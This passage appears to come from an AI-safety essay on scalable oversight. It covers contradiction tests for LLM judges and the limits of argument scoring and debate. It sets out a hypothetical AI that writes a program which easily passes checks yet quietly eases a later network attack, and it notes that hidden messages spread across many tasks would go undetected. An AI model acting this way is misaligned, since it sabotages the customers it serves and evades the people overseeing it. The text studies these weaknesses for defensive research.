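An empty phrase that passes as an argument for a claim will probably also pass as an argument for the claim's negation. The test for wiggle room can expose this flaw, but only if the AIs searching for contradictions find the phrase.

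An even simpler test for judges like those of Lyu and colleagues is to show the judge the same response twice, once with 7 as the correct answer and once with 8. If the judge accepts it both times, at least one verdict is wrong. A judge that accepts a certain phrase 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, will accept both versions for 36% of problems, so a test with ten problems would miss the flaw only about 1% of the time. If the judge accepts the phrase only 1% of the time, the test needs about 30,000 problems for a 95% chance of finding a contradiction. The test also misses errors that always favour the same side, such as consistently treating 51 as prime.

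An AI's free choices produce no contradictions. Suppose an AI can write the 50,000-line program in two ways. Neither version ever deletes a customer's file, but version A will make a later attack on the customer's network easier. The claims "version A never deletes a file" and "version B never deletes a file" are both true, so a perfect scoring function gives high scores to arguments for them and low scores to arguments against them. Each claim could even have a formal proof. The AI can therefore deliver version A without anyone finding a fault in the scores. Barstad's fixed templates would limit how the AI words its argument, but not which program it writes.

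People could ask directly whether version A makes an attack easier than version B does, and use debate or argument scoring to assess the answer. But they would have to suspect this kind of harm and have both versions to compare. Even then, they wouldn't detect a hidden message this way, because each version might be harmless by itself and have a meaning only as part of a pattern across thousands of tasks.
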